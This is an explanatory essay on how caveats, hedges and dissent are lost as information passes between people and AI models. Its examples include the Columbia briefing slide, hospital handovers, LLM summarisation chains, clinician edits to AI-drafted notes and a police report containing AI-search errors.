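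Momentum can harm patients. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults*, a related study of 48 Michigan hospitals, found that a full course of antibiotics was associated with more side effects among patients inappropriately diagnosed with pneumonia. The patients at highest risk of such a diagnosis included older people and those with dementia, who may find it hard to describe their symptoms.

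But the Michigan figures show that errors persisted, not that anyone lost a caveat. The number of days on antibiotics doesn't show whether the emergency doctor wrote "pneumonia" or "possible pneumonia". The ward doctor may have ignored a clear warning, or may have examined the patient and made the same mistake independently. Researchers could test this by comparing patients whose emergency notes contained a hedge with similar patients whose notes did not.

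In a review of care transitions, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes how a caveat could get lost. Emergency doctors often rule out the most dangerous explanations first. After excluding a perforated organ and a ruptured aortic aneurysm, a doctor may be certain that a patient's abdominal pain has no immediately life-threatening cause. The caveat is lost if the ward doctor takes that certainty to mean that the diagnosis is final, when it covered only immediate threats to life.

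AHRQ gives this as an example but doesn't estimate how often it happens. That would be hard to estimate because the measures available in emergency departments, such as preliminary diagnoses, don't quantify the uncertainty that clinicians acknowledge. Other things also go wrong at this step. In *Dropping the baton*, Horwitz, Meredith and Schuur (2009) asked staff at one academic hospital for examples of harm, and the causes included overcrowding and confusion over who was responsible for a patient waiting for a bed.

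The evidence on hospital discharge comes closer to showing lost caveats. AHRQ reports that discharge summaries often leave out test results that were still pending when the patient went home. "Result pending" is a caveat, and a family doctor who doesn't see it has little reason to chase the result. But the review finds much less research on diagnostic error at discharge than on discharge in general. One study it cites found a diagnostic error in 5.6% of unplanned readmissions within seven days. Those errors mostly concerned tests and clinical reasoning, and the figure doesn't show how many involved a missing caveat.

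### The bottom line of the Columbia slide

A slide can hold any wording, but its space is limited, and its title and layout give some points more importance than others. The best-known example of doubt being lost on a slide comes from January 2003, when the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch, and a team of engineers from NASA and its contractors was assessing whether the damage could endanger the crew on their return. Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

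The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces a slide from the team's briefing, with an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. The engineers had used a model called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam might have cut into the shuttle's heat-protection tiles. The slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Below the title were 11 short sentences in nested bullet points, which gave the slide six levels, counting the title.

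The key limitation was at the very bottom. The last two entries were "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database" and "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test". Readers had to divide the two volumes themselves to see that, by the engineers' estimate, the foam was 640 times larger than the pieces behind the model's test data. Later analysis reduced this to 400 times.

The title gave a different impression, because a hurried manager could easily take "conservatism" to mean that the damage was probably less than predicted. The word actually referred to the choice of test models. Tufte suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead. He also noted that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings that ranged from a barely relevant effect to damage that would kill everyone on board.

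The design expert Don Norman disagrees with this reading. In *In Defense of PowerPoint*, he argues that the engineers put the limitation in small type because they had considered it and thought it unimportant. "The fault is with the findings, not with the slides," he writes. He thinks the slide should have had less on it, with the details in a handout. Norman discloses that Microsoft, which makes PowerPoint, was one of his clients, though he had no relationship with the PowerPoint team. In an interview with Atkinson in *PowerPoint Usability*, he accepts part of Tufte's case, agreeing that bad summaries can leave out important qualifications.

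Norman is right that the slide reflected a mistaken conclusion. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the engineers decided that their limited analysis did not show a danger to the flight. But the Board also says they stressed the uncertainties at the briefing, including where the foam had hit and how far outside its range they had used Crater. Many of them still wanted photographs of the wing. The slide's title included their reassuring conclusion but left out their serious doubts about it.

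Tufte's account has a weakness as well, because the mission managers heard about the analysis without the slides. An hour after the briefing, Don McCormack, the manager who had received it, summarised it for them aloud. He mentioned that one case was unfinished and that "there is a lot of uncertainty in all this". The chair, Linda Ham, asked whether the absence of a burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, and McCormack agreed. A log entry at 8:59 that morning gave the "bottom line" that "there appears to be no safety of flight issue". The official minutes didn't mention the foam.

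So the slide conveyed at least some of the uncertainty, which was lost afterwards. The briefing had taken 40 minutes, and the managers' meeting allowed three minutes for the same subject. Tufte notes that the slides also circulated by email, so some managers may have read them. He doesn't show that the layout changed anyone's decision.

A clearer slide might not have saved the crew, because the fatal hole was in a panel on the front edge of the wing and this slide was about tiles. It would have helped most by strengthening the case for taking photographs, which might have revealed the hole. According to a press account on Tufte's website, *the columbia evidence*, NASA later banned PowerPoint from some briefings and required written findings for some technical reports. A written report has more room for a limitation, but the limitation may still be lost if someone has to summarise the report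 in three minutes.

### Risk labels and fault tickets

The engineers' request for photographs failed partly because of a rule that worked much like a box on a form. A contractor's manager had told one of the team's leaders that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. They thought the images were obviously important, but they couldn't prove they needed them without first seeing the damage. The rule gave them no way to report that uncertainty, because it treated a need as either mandatory or not. The team considered adding a slide about the request but dropped the idea.

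NASA's permanent risk records had similar problems. Some hazard reports listed a hazard as an "Accepted Risk" because of experience on earlier flights. A separate list of critical hazards had 3,233 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA granted a waiver when it could not redesign or replace a component. More than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without a review, but the word "waived" does not show when someone last checked the reasons.

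Labels also affected which problems were recorded. NASA's main problem database included only the foam strikes that someone had declared "in-flight anomalies", which hid how often foam hit the shuttle. All this evidence comes from the investigation of one disaster, so it doesn't show how often risk labels fail.

The evidence from ordinary workplace software is thinner still. The Post Office Inquiry's *Peak Incident Management System, Live Incidents/Defects* (2007) contains one example, a fault ticket from Horizon, the accounting system that UK post office branches used. In June 2007, a support engineer wrote: "I never really expected the root cause to be investigated or fixed." She added that a typo that had broken a workaround had been fixed long ago. Two days later, a colleague set the defect cause to "General - User" and closed the ticket three seconds afterwards.

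Anyone counting tickets by cause would have blamed this fault on a user, although the engineer's note suggests that nobody had investigated the root cause. The colleague may have had another reason for choosing that code, or it may have been the usual choice when no other code fitted. One ticket can't show whether this was common.

The Post Office held branch managers responsible for money missing from their accounts, so it mattered whom people blamed for problems with Horizon. According to a Post Office board paper, a court found a "material risk" that bugs could cause such shortfalls. The court also criticised the Post Office and Fujitsu, the company behind Horizon, for assuming too quickly that the branch manager was at fault. But that criticism concerned how they investigated problems in general, so it isn't evidence that the cause codes misled anyone.

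Another Horizon ticket shows that free text can preserve doubt. At a hearing of the Post Office Inquiry (2023), a former support engineer answered questions about a case in which a counter had charged a customer £30 despite receiving a message that the transaction had failed. The ticket quoted an earlier note saying that this "may be an issue with script … or a user error". If the engineer had been able to enter only one cause, he would have had to choose between the two.

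There seem to be no comparable documented cases involving customer databases or the action items that AI systems write after meetings. An action item usually has a task, a name and a date, so a condition such as "only if the accounts look sound" could easily be left out. But nobody appears to have measured how often that happens.

### Would a confidence field help?

Replacing every fixed field with free text would make records harder to compare and sort. NASA's centres and contractors once used the problem database in different ways, so nobody could compare entries across it. Malani and colleagues could compare 68 hospitals because they applied the same criteria to all of them. A support manager can use a fixed field to sort thousands of tickets by cause in seconds, but doesn't have time to read them all.

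An organization could instead add a field for confidence, which would make doubt searchable too. If a coder could mark an inpatient's pneumonia as unconfirmed, researchers could count cases with and without the doubtful ones. AHRQ describes SBAR-DR, a handoff form for emergency departments on which clinicians record both the working diagnosis and how certain it is. Handoff quality improved after it was introduced, but clinicians did not perceive less diagnostic uncertainty. The field may still have worked, because it is meant to pass doubt on to the next clinician.

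The main weakness of a confidence field is that people can fill it in mechanically. The Horizon ticket was closed three seconds after the cause code was entered, which suggests but doesn't prove that someone was completing a formality. Language models can do the same, as the nearly uniform ratings in Zhang and colleagues' experiment show.

Suppose the manufacturer in the supplier example requires a confidence rating of "low", "medium" or "high" for every delivery forecast, and its staff choose "medium" for 95 out of 100. The field is then almost useless, even though it is always filled in. It could even do harm if an analyst enters "medium" and then leaves out "I could not open the supplier's latest accounts" because she feels she has already dealt with the uncertainty.

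The company could detect this by checking whether deliveries rated "high" arrive on time more often than those rated "low". It could also require a short reason for each rating, which is harder to give without thinking, though a busy analyst could still enter something uninformative, such as "see email".

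## Loss over several handoffs

A caveat that survives the analyst's email still has to survive the slide and the board paper. Even if every writer is fairly careful, small losses add up. The simplest way to estimate the total is to assume that each handoff keeps the same share r of whatever reached it. Retention, the share of the original items still present and correct, is then r × r after two handoffs and, after n handoffs,

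retention = r^n

If each of the three people in the supplier example keeps 80% of the caveats they receive, the board paper will contain about 51% of the original caveats (0.8³). If each keeps 50%, it will contain 12.5%.

The formula assumes that every handoff does equal damage, that every item is equally easy to lose, and that nobody restores a lost item by going back to the draft. An experiment with hospital doctors gives some idea of how wrong these assumptions can be.

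### Five doctors in a chain

In *An experimental comparison of handover methods* (2007), Bhabra and colleagues had five doctors pass information about 12 fictional patients, with 20 facts per patient, along a chain. They compared speech alone, speech with note-taking, and speech with a printed sheet. In the table's prediction, r is the share of facts kept at the first handoff.

| Method | Kept after one handoff | Predicted after five | Kept after five |
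|---|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | 33% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Note-taking | 92% | 66% | 85.5% |
| Printed sheet | 100% | 100% | About 99% |

An average of half a fact per patient reached the end of the chain with speech alone, compared with about 17 of the 20 with notes. The formula predicted too much loss in both cases, because doctors lost a larger share of the facts at the first handoff than at later ones. The doctors who relied on speech kept 33% of the facts at the first handoff but an average of 52% at each of the next four. With notes, the figures were 92% and 98%.

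One possible reason is that the first listener had to remember 20 facts about each patient and the next listener only about seven. Another is that some facts are easier to pass on than others. Suppose ten facts about a patient each have a 90% chance of being passed on at each handoff, and ten others have a 30% chance. The first handoff would keep about 12 of the 20, or 60%. After five handoffs about six would remain, nearly all from the first group, because most of the second group would be lost early. The formula would predict fewer than two, because it assumes that every handoff keeps 60%.

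A chain of handoffs can seem to have stopped losing information when the details most easily lost, which can include caveats, are already gone. If a caveat has a 30% chance of surviving each handoff, it has less than a 3% chance of surviving three, even if the average fact is much more likely to survive.

The doctors lost important facts as often as minor ones, so there is little reason to expect people under pressure to keep even the important caveats. But the experiment was small, and it tracked facts about patients, not caveats, so it can't show whether the doctors would have lost "possible pneumonia" sooner than a blood pressure reading.

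### Doubt in a spoken handover

Caveats are harder to track than facts in speech because a caveat may be a single word. *Frequency of medical students' language expressing implicit uncertainty in simulated handovers* (Gärtner, Prediger and colleagues, 2022) counted such words. In the study, 87 final-year students from three German medical faculties played junior doctors on their first day. Each student saw three patients, played by actors, and then handed them over to another student.

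In the 261 handovers, the researchers found 1,879 expressions that weakened a piece of information and 1,505 that strengthened one, a combined average of about 13 per handover. The most common weakening word was "maybe", as in "maybe you need to run a CT scan". Only 7% of all the expressions were about how strong or weak the evidence was, and the students mentioned a lack of evidence just once.

It is unclear how much the hedges would have helped. The students used the fewest weakening words for the two patients whose diagnoses they most often got right, which suggests that the hedges reflected real doubt. But they also used the fewest strengthening words for those two, so they may just have had less to say. For each of the six patients, weakening words made up 53% to 57% of the total, too narrow a range for a listener to pick out the doubtful cases.

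Harendza, Bacher and colleagues (2023) analyzed the same recordings further in *Implicit expression of uncertainty in medical students*, dividing the students' reasoning into 6,358 segments. Plain statements were the most common. The students more often strengthened than weakened their reports of what they had done or found, but they more often weakened than strengthened their recommendations for next steps, the part the next doctor would act on.

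A hedged recommendation is also easy to misread. "Maybe you need to run a CT scan" could mean that the student doubts the diagnosis, doubts that a scan would help, or is being polite to a colleague. Gärtner and colleagues did not test whether listeners noticed the hedges or how they understood them, and no listener handed the patients on to anyone else.

### Retelling a forecast

The clearest evidence that people lose caveats faster than claims comes from an economics study, *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025). Participants listened to recordings of economic forecasts and passed them on in voice messages. Other participants heard either an original recording or a retold one, then stated their own beliefs, and their pay depended on their answers. This let the researchers measure separately how much of the forecast and how much of the information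 about its reliability got through.

Graeber and colleagues found that people retelling a claim lost more than twice as much of the information about its reliability as of the claim itself, however they were paid. *Lost in Transmission*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that reliable and unreliable forecasts had similar effects on listeners' beliefs after retelling. The retellers had no reason to hide anything, and the researchers paid them to be accurate.

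If information about a claim's reliability is lost at twice the rate of the claim itself, the gap grows quickly over several handoffs. Suppose each handoff loses 20% of the claim and 40% of the reliability information. After three handoffs, 51% of the claim would remain but only 22% of the reliability information. However, the experiment tested only one spoken retelling. An analyst who can copy and paste a source note has a much easier task than someone recording a voice message from memory.

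People can also drop a hedged claim altogether. *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling* (2012) reports experiments in which people heard spontaneous speech containing precise quantities, some of them hedged. Listeners remembered the hedged quantities better, but were less likely to mention them when retelling the conversation to someone else. Forgetting therefore can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people prefer to repeat what they can vouch for.

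This kind of loss makes a text sound more certain even though no one has removed a "probably" from any sentence. If the supplier draft had ten claims, four of them hedged, and the analyst passed on only the other six, each sentence in her email would be accurate, but the head of purchasing couldn't tell from it how much of the draft was uncertain.

People's existing views partly determine what they add when they retell something. The American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (2022) describes research by Melumad and colleagues on people who summarised news for one another. People who felt they knew more than their audience wanted to give guidance, so they added their own opinions, and they made these more negative to get attention. Letting people read the original reduced this tendency but didn't remove it. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*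 summarises earlier findings that people pass on the information about a risk that fits their first impression and neglect the rest. A group can become more convinced of its initial view even when the original information supported the opposite one. An analyst who distrusts the supplier might therefore mention only the 30% chance of a late delivery.

### Too many handoffs or too few words?

A board paper is shorter than the draft it came from, so it would lose some caveats even if the finance office had worked directly from the draft. To measure the loss caused by the handoffs themselves, researchers need to compare texts of the same length, some written directly from the draft and others produced through several handoffs.

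Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, studied repeated summarising using 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Paid online workers cut each abstract from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, other workers cut those summaries to 500, and so on down to 64 characters, about the length of a headline. For comparison, other workers summarised the original abstract directly to each of the five lengths. For each abstract, the researchers collected eight summaries at each length by each method and checked them against a list of facts from the original.

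Summaries passed through the chain represented the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. The drop was larger for the conclusion than for any other kind of information, such as who took part or what the treatment was. This is surprising because the instructions asked for the most important information, and the conclusion is the main point of an abstract.

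A conclusion can contain its own caveats. One conclusion on the researchers' list was that coffee drinking "was inversely associated with total and cause-specific mortality in non-smokers". A worker who wrote that coffee helps people live longer would have dropped the limit to non-smokers and turned an association into a cause. The headline result doesn't separate such losses from other mistakes, so it can't show how much of the 25-point gap came from missing caveats.

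When an intermediate summary was good, the texts that followed it were less distorted than summaries written directly from the original, probably because someone had already picked out the essentials. If the analyst writes a short, accurate email with the caveats next to the claims they limit, the head of purchasing may make a better slide from it than from a long draft. Summaries that kept more of the original's key phrases also distorted its meaning less than those that reworded them. For a busy intermediary, copying a caveat word for word is quicker and safer than paraphrasing it.

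### Chains of translation

Researchers have used much longer chains to study language models, which can pass a text along many more times than people would have the patience for. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English news articles, book summaries and film scripts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. A separate model checked how many facts in each version agreed with the original.

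In one chain of translations through Thai, the original news report described a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. In the tenth round's version, a bus was fined $50,000. In the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

Chains through French, German or Dutch lost much less than those through Thai or Chinese. In the worst chain, which used four other languages and two models, only 5.4% of the facts were still correct after ten rounds, and 4% after 100. The formula badly underestimates what remained in this chain. The first ten rounds give an r of about 75% per round, which predicts that practically nothing would remain after 100. The last 4% may be facts that are hard to lose, or it may be the lowest score that the checking model tended to give.

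Ten rounds in that chain involved 50 translations, more than any office document is likely to go through. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The more useful finding for an office is that the loss depended on the temperature setting and the prompt. With the temperature close to 0, a chain through French lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed almost unchanged, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept getting worse. A stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any details, also helped.

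All these results concern factual content, not certainty, so they don't contradict Belem and colleagues' finding that a temperature of 0 made rewritten sentences sound more certain.

### One hundred AI summaries

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) measured both facts and certainty in text passed along chains of 100 steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran each chain 100 times with one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. At every step, the model received only the previous text and an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. After the last step, it rewrote the text for a human reader.

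For the test of facts, the researchers invented a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and tracked 26 details in it. On average, 8.8 details (34%) remained at the end, in a text of about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. Only about a third of the details survived to that point, compared with about 81% if each step had kept the same share.

The city's name survived in every chain, and the project's cost survived in most. Most of the percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared. Half the hedges were gone after one step, so the number of handoffs typical in an office would be enough to lose them.

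Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that tentative claims reach readers without their qualifications, but the evidence for this is thin. The article had only two hedges, including one in a councillor's warning that the budget was "likely to increase". The claims the researchers tracked disappeared as quickly as the hedges did. If the whole warning disappeared, and not just the word "likely", readers missed an objection but were not led to think that the increase was certain.

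The loss of dissent is clearer. The article named a councillor who had voted against the plan and gave his reasons. Only 1% of people who read the final version could identify him. On four factual questions, readers of the original averaged 81% correct, and readers of the final version averaged 42%. Readers of the final version rated their text as less sufficient, so they noticed something was missing, but they supported the project about as much as readers of the original did.

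### How certain a text becomes

To test certainty, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most cautious called the link "speculative", and the most assertive called it a "mathematical fact". On another measure, which rated how assertive each text sounded from 0 to 10, the originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten scored close to 4.4.

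The cautious texts became more confident and the assertive ones less so. In Belem and colleagues' repeated paraphrases, by contrast, the text mainly drifted towards certainty. Both results could be right if models pull texts towards a moderate level of confidence and most scientific and medical sentences start below it. The papers used different models, instructions and measures, so this is only one way to reconcile them.

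A moderate tone would make a forecast based on a signed contract and one based on a rumour sound almost equally sure. The voice messages in Graeber and colleagues' experiment had much the same effect after a single retelling, although people produced them.

The researchers then had people rate either the original or the final version of the most cautious and most assertive kinds of text on scales from 1 to 7.

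| Rating | Cautious, original | Cautious, final | Assertive, original | Assertive, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Level of confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |

Readers preferred the final versions, which is worrying if they take a smooth text for a reliable one. But the originals were deliberately hedged to an extreme, which makes a text tiresome to read. A fairer comparison would be with a text that had one or two well-placed caveats. Despite their higher ratings, the final versions did not make people more willing to use sweeteners.

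### What happens to disagreement

Two further experiments by Ghafouri and Ferrara concern dissent. In one, the original text gave three views on how organisations should handle personal data and stated that each involved trade-offs. After 100 steps, the texts retained an average of 0.91 of the three views, and only 59% still acknowledged any trade-off. The model had often replaced "some observers suggest" with a framework of principles or pillars. This loses more than the US white paper's change from named agencies to "most analysts", because a list of principles doesn't show that anyone disagrees.

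The other experiment put four arguments into one text. The researchers expected people to find two of them strong and two weak. The final texts contained 25% of the key ideas from the strong arguments and 14% of those from the weak ones. When each argument went through a chain alone, the gap nearly disappeared. An objection's chance of survival therefore depends on what else is in the document. People might pass on "I could not open the supplier's latest accounts" if it came in a two-line email, but drop it from a full report that also quoted an attractive price.

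Readers noticed that the final text was less balanced. Their agreement that it presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7, and they became less confident in their own opinions. A reader who notices that something is missing may ask what the other side said, but this only helps if someone earlier in the chain still knows.

The last step, in which the model rewrote the text for a human reader, usually changed little apart from emotion. 96% of anxious posts stayed recognisably anxious through 100 steps, but only 27% did after that final rewrite, and most of the rest became hopeful. These were social media posts about changing jobs, so the result may not apply to business documents, but it is a reason to state warnings explicitly instead of relying on a worried tone.

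### Capable models and message formats

Models can pass information to one another without heavy loss. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested chains of six handoffs with invented work briefs, each containing 12 facts such as names, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions. At every handoff, a model had to reproduce the complete brief in one of five formats, from ordinary prose to JSON, a text format that labels every item.

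A strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, still kept at least 97.3% of the facts correct after six handoffs in every format. The best results came from ordinary prose with an instruction to convey every fact and copy numbers and names exactly. This kept all the facts and used about a quarter fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models process) than JSON. An office that uses a capable model may therefore need only one extra sentence in its prompt and no special format.

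Format mattered much more for a weak model with 1.5 billion parameters. The formula also worked well for one format and badly for the other:

| Format, weak model | Kept after one handoff | Predicted after six | Kept after six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with instruction to be exact | 96% | 79% | 82% |
| JSON | 80% | 26% | 75% |

With prose, the weak model lost a little at each handoff, much as the formula assumes. With JSON, it made most of its mistakes when it first converted the brief into the required fields, and then copied the fields quite faithfully. An organization that uses small, cheap models to move information between systems should therefore check the first conversion most carefully.

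Zeng also inserted an error halfway through the weak model's chains by changing the name of the person responsible for a task. The wrong name was still there at the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. The error caused no detectable damage to the other 11 facts, but nothing in the chain corrected it.

These tests measured only facts. Some facts, such as a prohibition or a deadline, can limit a claim as a caveat does, but the briefs had no likelihoods or conflicting views. There is also some sign that words can survive when their meaning is lost. In three formats, the weak model's final messages scored higher for containing the original words than for letting a reader answer questions correctly. Xia and colleagues warn of a similar problem with uncertainty, which they call structural flattening, where a value survives but loses its link to what it qualifies. The "70%", for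 example, might reach the board but appear to describe the chance of a lower price.

The gap between Zeng's results and those of Ghafouri and Ferrara probably comes mainly from the instructions, although the models differed too. Zeng asked for a complete copy, while Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts. A smaller experiment supports this. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) repeated an earlier telephone game in which 15 AI agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message drifted from the original significantly faster. That experiment used an old model, GPT-3.5, and measured only overall similarity in meaning, which would barely change if one "probably" were lost.

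Most office handoffs resemble the request for the important parts. The head of purchasing wants a slide because he doesn't want the whole note. Zeng's result shows that a capable model can keep nearly everything when it has room, but whoever makes a slide has to choose what to leave out.

### Chains of people and models

Nobody appears to have studied what happens to caveats in a real organization when both people and models pass the work along, as in the supplier example. Graeber and colleagues measured reliability, but only across one retelling by people. Ghafouri and Ferrara measured certainty, but only models passed the text on, and the people who received the final version had nobody to send it to.

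Chains that mix people and AI models can be studied, since researchers have already built them for fiction. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), a story passed through planning, writing, reviewing and revising. People did all four steps in some chains, and in others they did only the planning or only the revising and a model did the rest. However, stories have no caveats to lose, and people don't use them to decide what to buy.

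Multiplying a rate from a study of models by a rate from a study of people gives a sound estimate for a mixed chain only if the two rates are independent, and they may not be. If a model keeps 80% of the caveats and a person keeps 60%, the product is 48%. But the person may lose fewer caveats than that 60% rate implies if the model has already removed the ones that are easiest to lose, or more if the model has made the text so smooth that the person sees no reason to treat any sentence with care.

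Offices also differ from the experiments in ways that could make the loss larger or smaller. The task changes at each handoff, from shortening a note to filling a slide to persuading a board, whereas the AI chains repeated one instruction. On the other hand, the analyst knows the supplier, and the head of purchasing can ask her what she meant, which an online worker shortening a stranger's summary can't do. Both may also have to explain themselves if the delivery is late.

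## Review before a text is sent on: hospital notes and workplace cases

The experiments on long chains left out a step that most organizations count on, in which somebody reads the AI draft, corrects it and takes responsibility for it. The largest comparison of AI drafts with the texts that people finally signed suggests that reviewers do not generally remove hedges, even though busy people tend to prefer short, definite sentences when tidying a text.

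### What clinicians change in AI-drafted notes

In late 2023, University of California Health began piloting two commercial systems that listen to outpatient appointments and draft the clinician's note. The clinician edits the draft and signs it, and colleagues who were not at the appointment may later rely on it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared drafts with final notes in 62,811 sections, such as the physical exam or the treatment plan.

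A program paired similar sentences in the two versions and treated a pair as a replacement if the sentences were not nearly identical, as when "This patient has pneumonia" becomes "This patient likely has pneumonia". It then searched the changed words for 536 hedging terms. Three of the researchers had labelled each term as making a text more certain, less certain or neither.

| Hedges in the replaced text | Sections |
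|---|---|
| None before or after editing | 52,920 |
| Only after editing | 4,803 |
| Only before editing | 3,135 |
| Both before and after | 1,953 |

Clinicians added hedges to unhedged wording about one and a half times as often as they removed hedges completely. By the researchers' labels, the edits made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. This tendency appeared with both vendors' systems but varied between specialties. Among the 15 specialties the paper lists, dermatologists' edits shifted the text furthest towards uncertainty, while urologists' and endocrinologists' edits made it more certain on average.

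These reviewers had two advantages over the analyst in the supplier example. They had been in the room, so they could compare the draft with what they remembered, not just check it for consistency. The analyst never spoke to the supplier. The reviewers also had a reason to want hedges. In earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and described phrases such as "low suspicion" as a form of legal protection. The analyst is unlikely to be sued for leaving out "probably".

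### More hedges or just more words?

The clinicians' replacements were also longer than the original wording, averaging 5.45 words per section compared with 3.8. The total number of hedges rose from 6,990 in the original wording to 10,381 in the replacements, but the rate only rose from about 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words. Most of the increase came from clinicians writing more, and very little from their hedging more heavily. The result is weaker than the total counts suggest, but it still contradicts the idea that reviewers remove hedges.

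A larger gap is that the paired comparison excludes the 216,199 sentences clinicians dropped from the drafts and the 165,939 they inserted. If a clinician rewrote a sentence so heavily that the program could not match it to the original, it was counted as one dropped sentence and one inserted sentence. The inserted sentences contained 77,981 hedges, far more than the replacements did.

Zhou and colleagues say the edited sections contained more hedges overall after revision, but they do not report how many hedges were in the sentences clinicians dropped. If the dropped sentences averaged more than 0.38 hedges each, clinicians removed more hedges than they added. This is quite possible, since the inserted sentences averaged 0.47. But clinicians may have dropped many sentences because they were repetitive or irrelevant, in which case losing the hedges in them did no harm.

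The word list is crude in places. It includes "or" and "if", so "no nausea or vomiting" counts as hedged, and those two words appear in eight of the ten most common replacements. The three labels also don't measure how strong a hedge is. The most common replacement changed "likely" to "possibly", which makes a diagnosis sound much less probable, but the score would presumably stay the same because both words would normally count as uncertain.

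The researchers did not check either version against a recording of the appointment. When a doctor adds "likely", she may be restoring a doubt she expressed to the patient or protecting herself against a complaint. When she deletes "possible", a test result may have settled the question. The study shows whether the edits made the wording more or less certain, but not whether they made it more accurate.

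### Readers who can't tell whether anyone checked

The next reader can at least see from a clinician's signature who is responsible for the note. The signature doesn't show how carefully that person read it, and in some workplaces AI drafts have made this harder to judge.

*Between Equality and Uniformity*, by Klöpper, Lippert and colleagues, reports early interviews at a Norwegian financial institution where an AI system now summarises customers' calls to a hotline. The hotline staff are responsible for checking the summaries, which caseworkers and supervisors then read. At first, all the hotline staff reviewed and corrected the summaries to some extent. Later, some made few changes or none, while others rewrote nearly everything. Their earlier habits did not reliably predict how much they would edit, since some who used to write only brief notes now revised almost the whole text.

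Caseworkers can no longer tell whether a colleague has edited a summary, so they have to assume that somebody has checked it and that nothing important is missing. Before the change, when a hotline worker wrote only a few key points, the note was visibly incomplete, and caseworkers often phoned to ask for more. Those calls annoyed people and have become less common, but they also gave caseworkers a chance to learn what the note had left out. The AI summary looks equally complete whether or not anyone has read it, so caseworkers have less reason to ask.

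These are preliminary findings from one organization, and the interviews did not measure how many errors got through. In the terms used for the supplier example, the caseworker loses the information that a check was not made. The summary may be accurate, but it would still be useful to know that nobody has reviewed it.

A survey suggests that the assumption is often wrong. Lee and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 people who use AI at work when they scrutinised its output. Respondents reported doing so about 59% of the time, according to Saunders's summary of the 2025 study in *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something*. People with more confidence in the tool reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. One common reason for not checking was that the task seemed too trivial, such as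 summarising meeting minutes. Only 23 of the 319 had ever checked a source that the tool cited.

People may overstate their diligence in surveys, so 59% could be too high. On the other hand, some of the unchecked output was presumably unimportant or never shared. The survey didn't measure what people told their colleagues, so it can't show how often someone forwards unchecked work as if it were checked.

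Even a conscientious reviewer may notice a false statement in a summary but miss an omitted condition, because she has to remember the meeting or open the transcript to know it is missing. Fewer people may now remember the meeting. Saunders describes a randomized trial of Microsoft's AI assistant among 7,137 workers at 66 companies, in which people who had the tool were more likely to arrive at meetings over five minutes late and to leave over ten minutes early. If the finance director raises her objection in the last ten minutes, a colleague who has already left won't know from memory that the summary omits it.

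### A football match that never took place

The best-documented case of unchecked AI text moving through an organization comes from West Midlands Police in England. In autumn 2025, the force assessed the risks of a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. It advised Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group, which decided to exclude the visiting club's fans. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee and the chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, later investigated how the force had reached its advice.

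Much of the assessment concerned disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier. On 1 October, officers from the two countries discussed it in an unrecorded video meeting. The West Midlands officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. On 7 October, the force briefed the advisory group orally. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that the commander's briefing was not materially inaccurate, except that another officer introduced a discrepancy about burning flags.

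The claims became less accurate once the force wrote them down. The group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for keeping the fans out, and a senior officer replied by letter on 10 October. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), some of the questionable information in that letter came from an AI search. On 16 October the group decided on the ban. It met again on 24 October to consider the matter afresh, and the force supplied a longer report that repeated the earlier errors and added more.

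| Police report for the 24 October meeting | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi had played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw "innocent members of the public into the river" | One Maccabi supporter was thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group |
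| Fans committed "serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers" | An official Dutch report mentions one assault on one driver |
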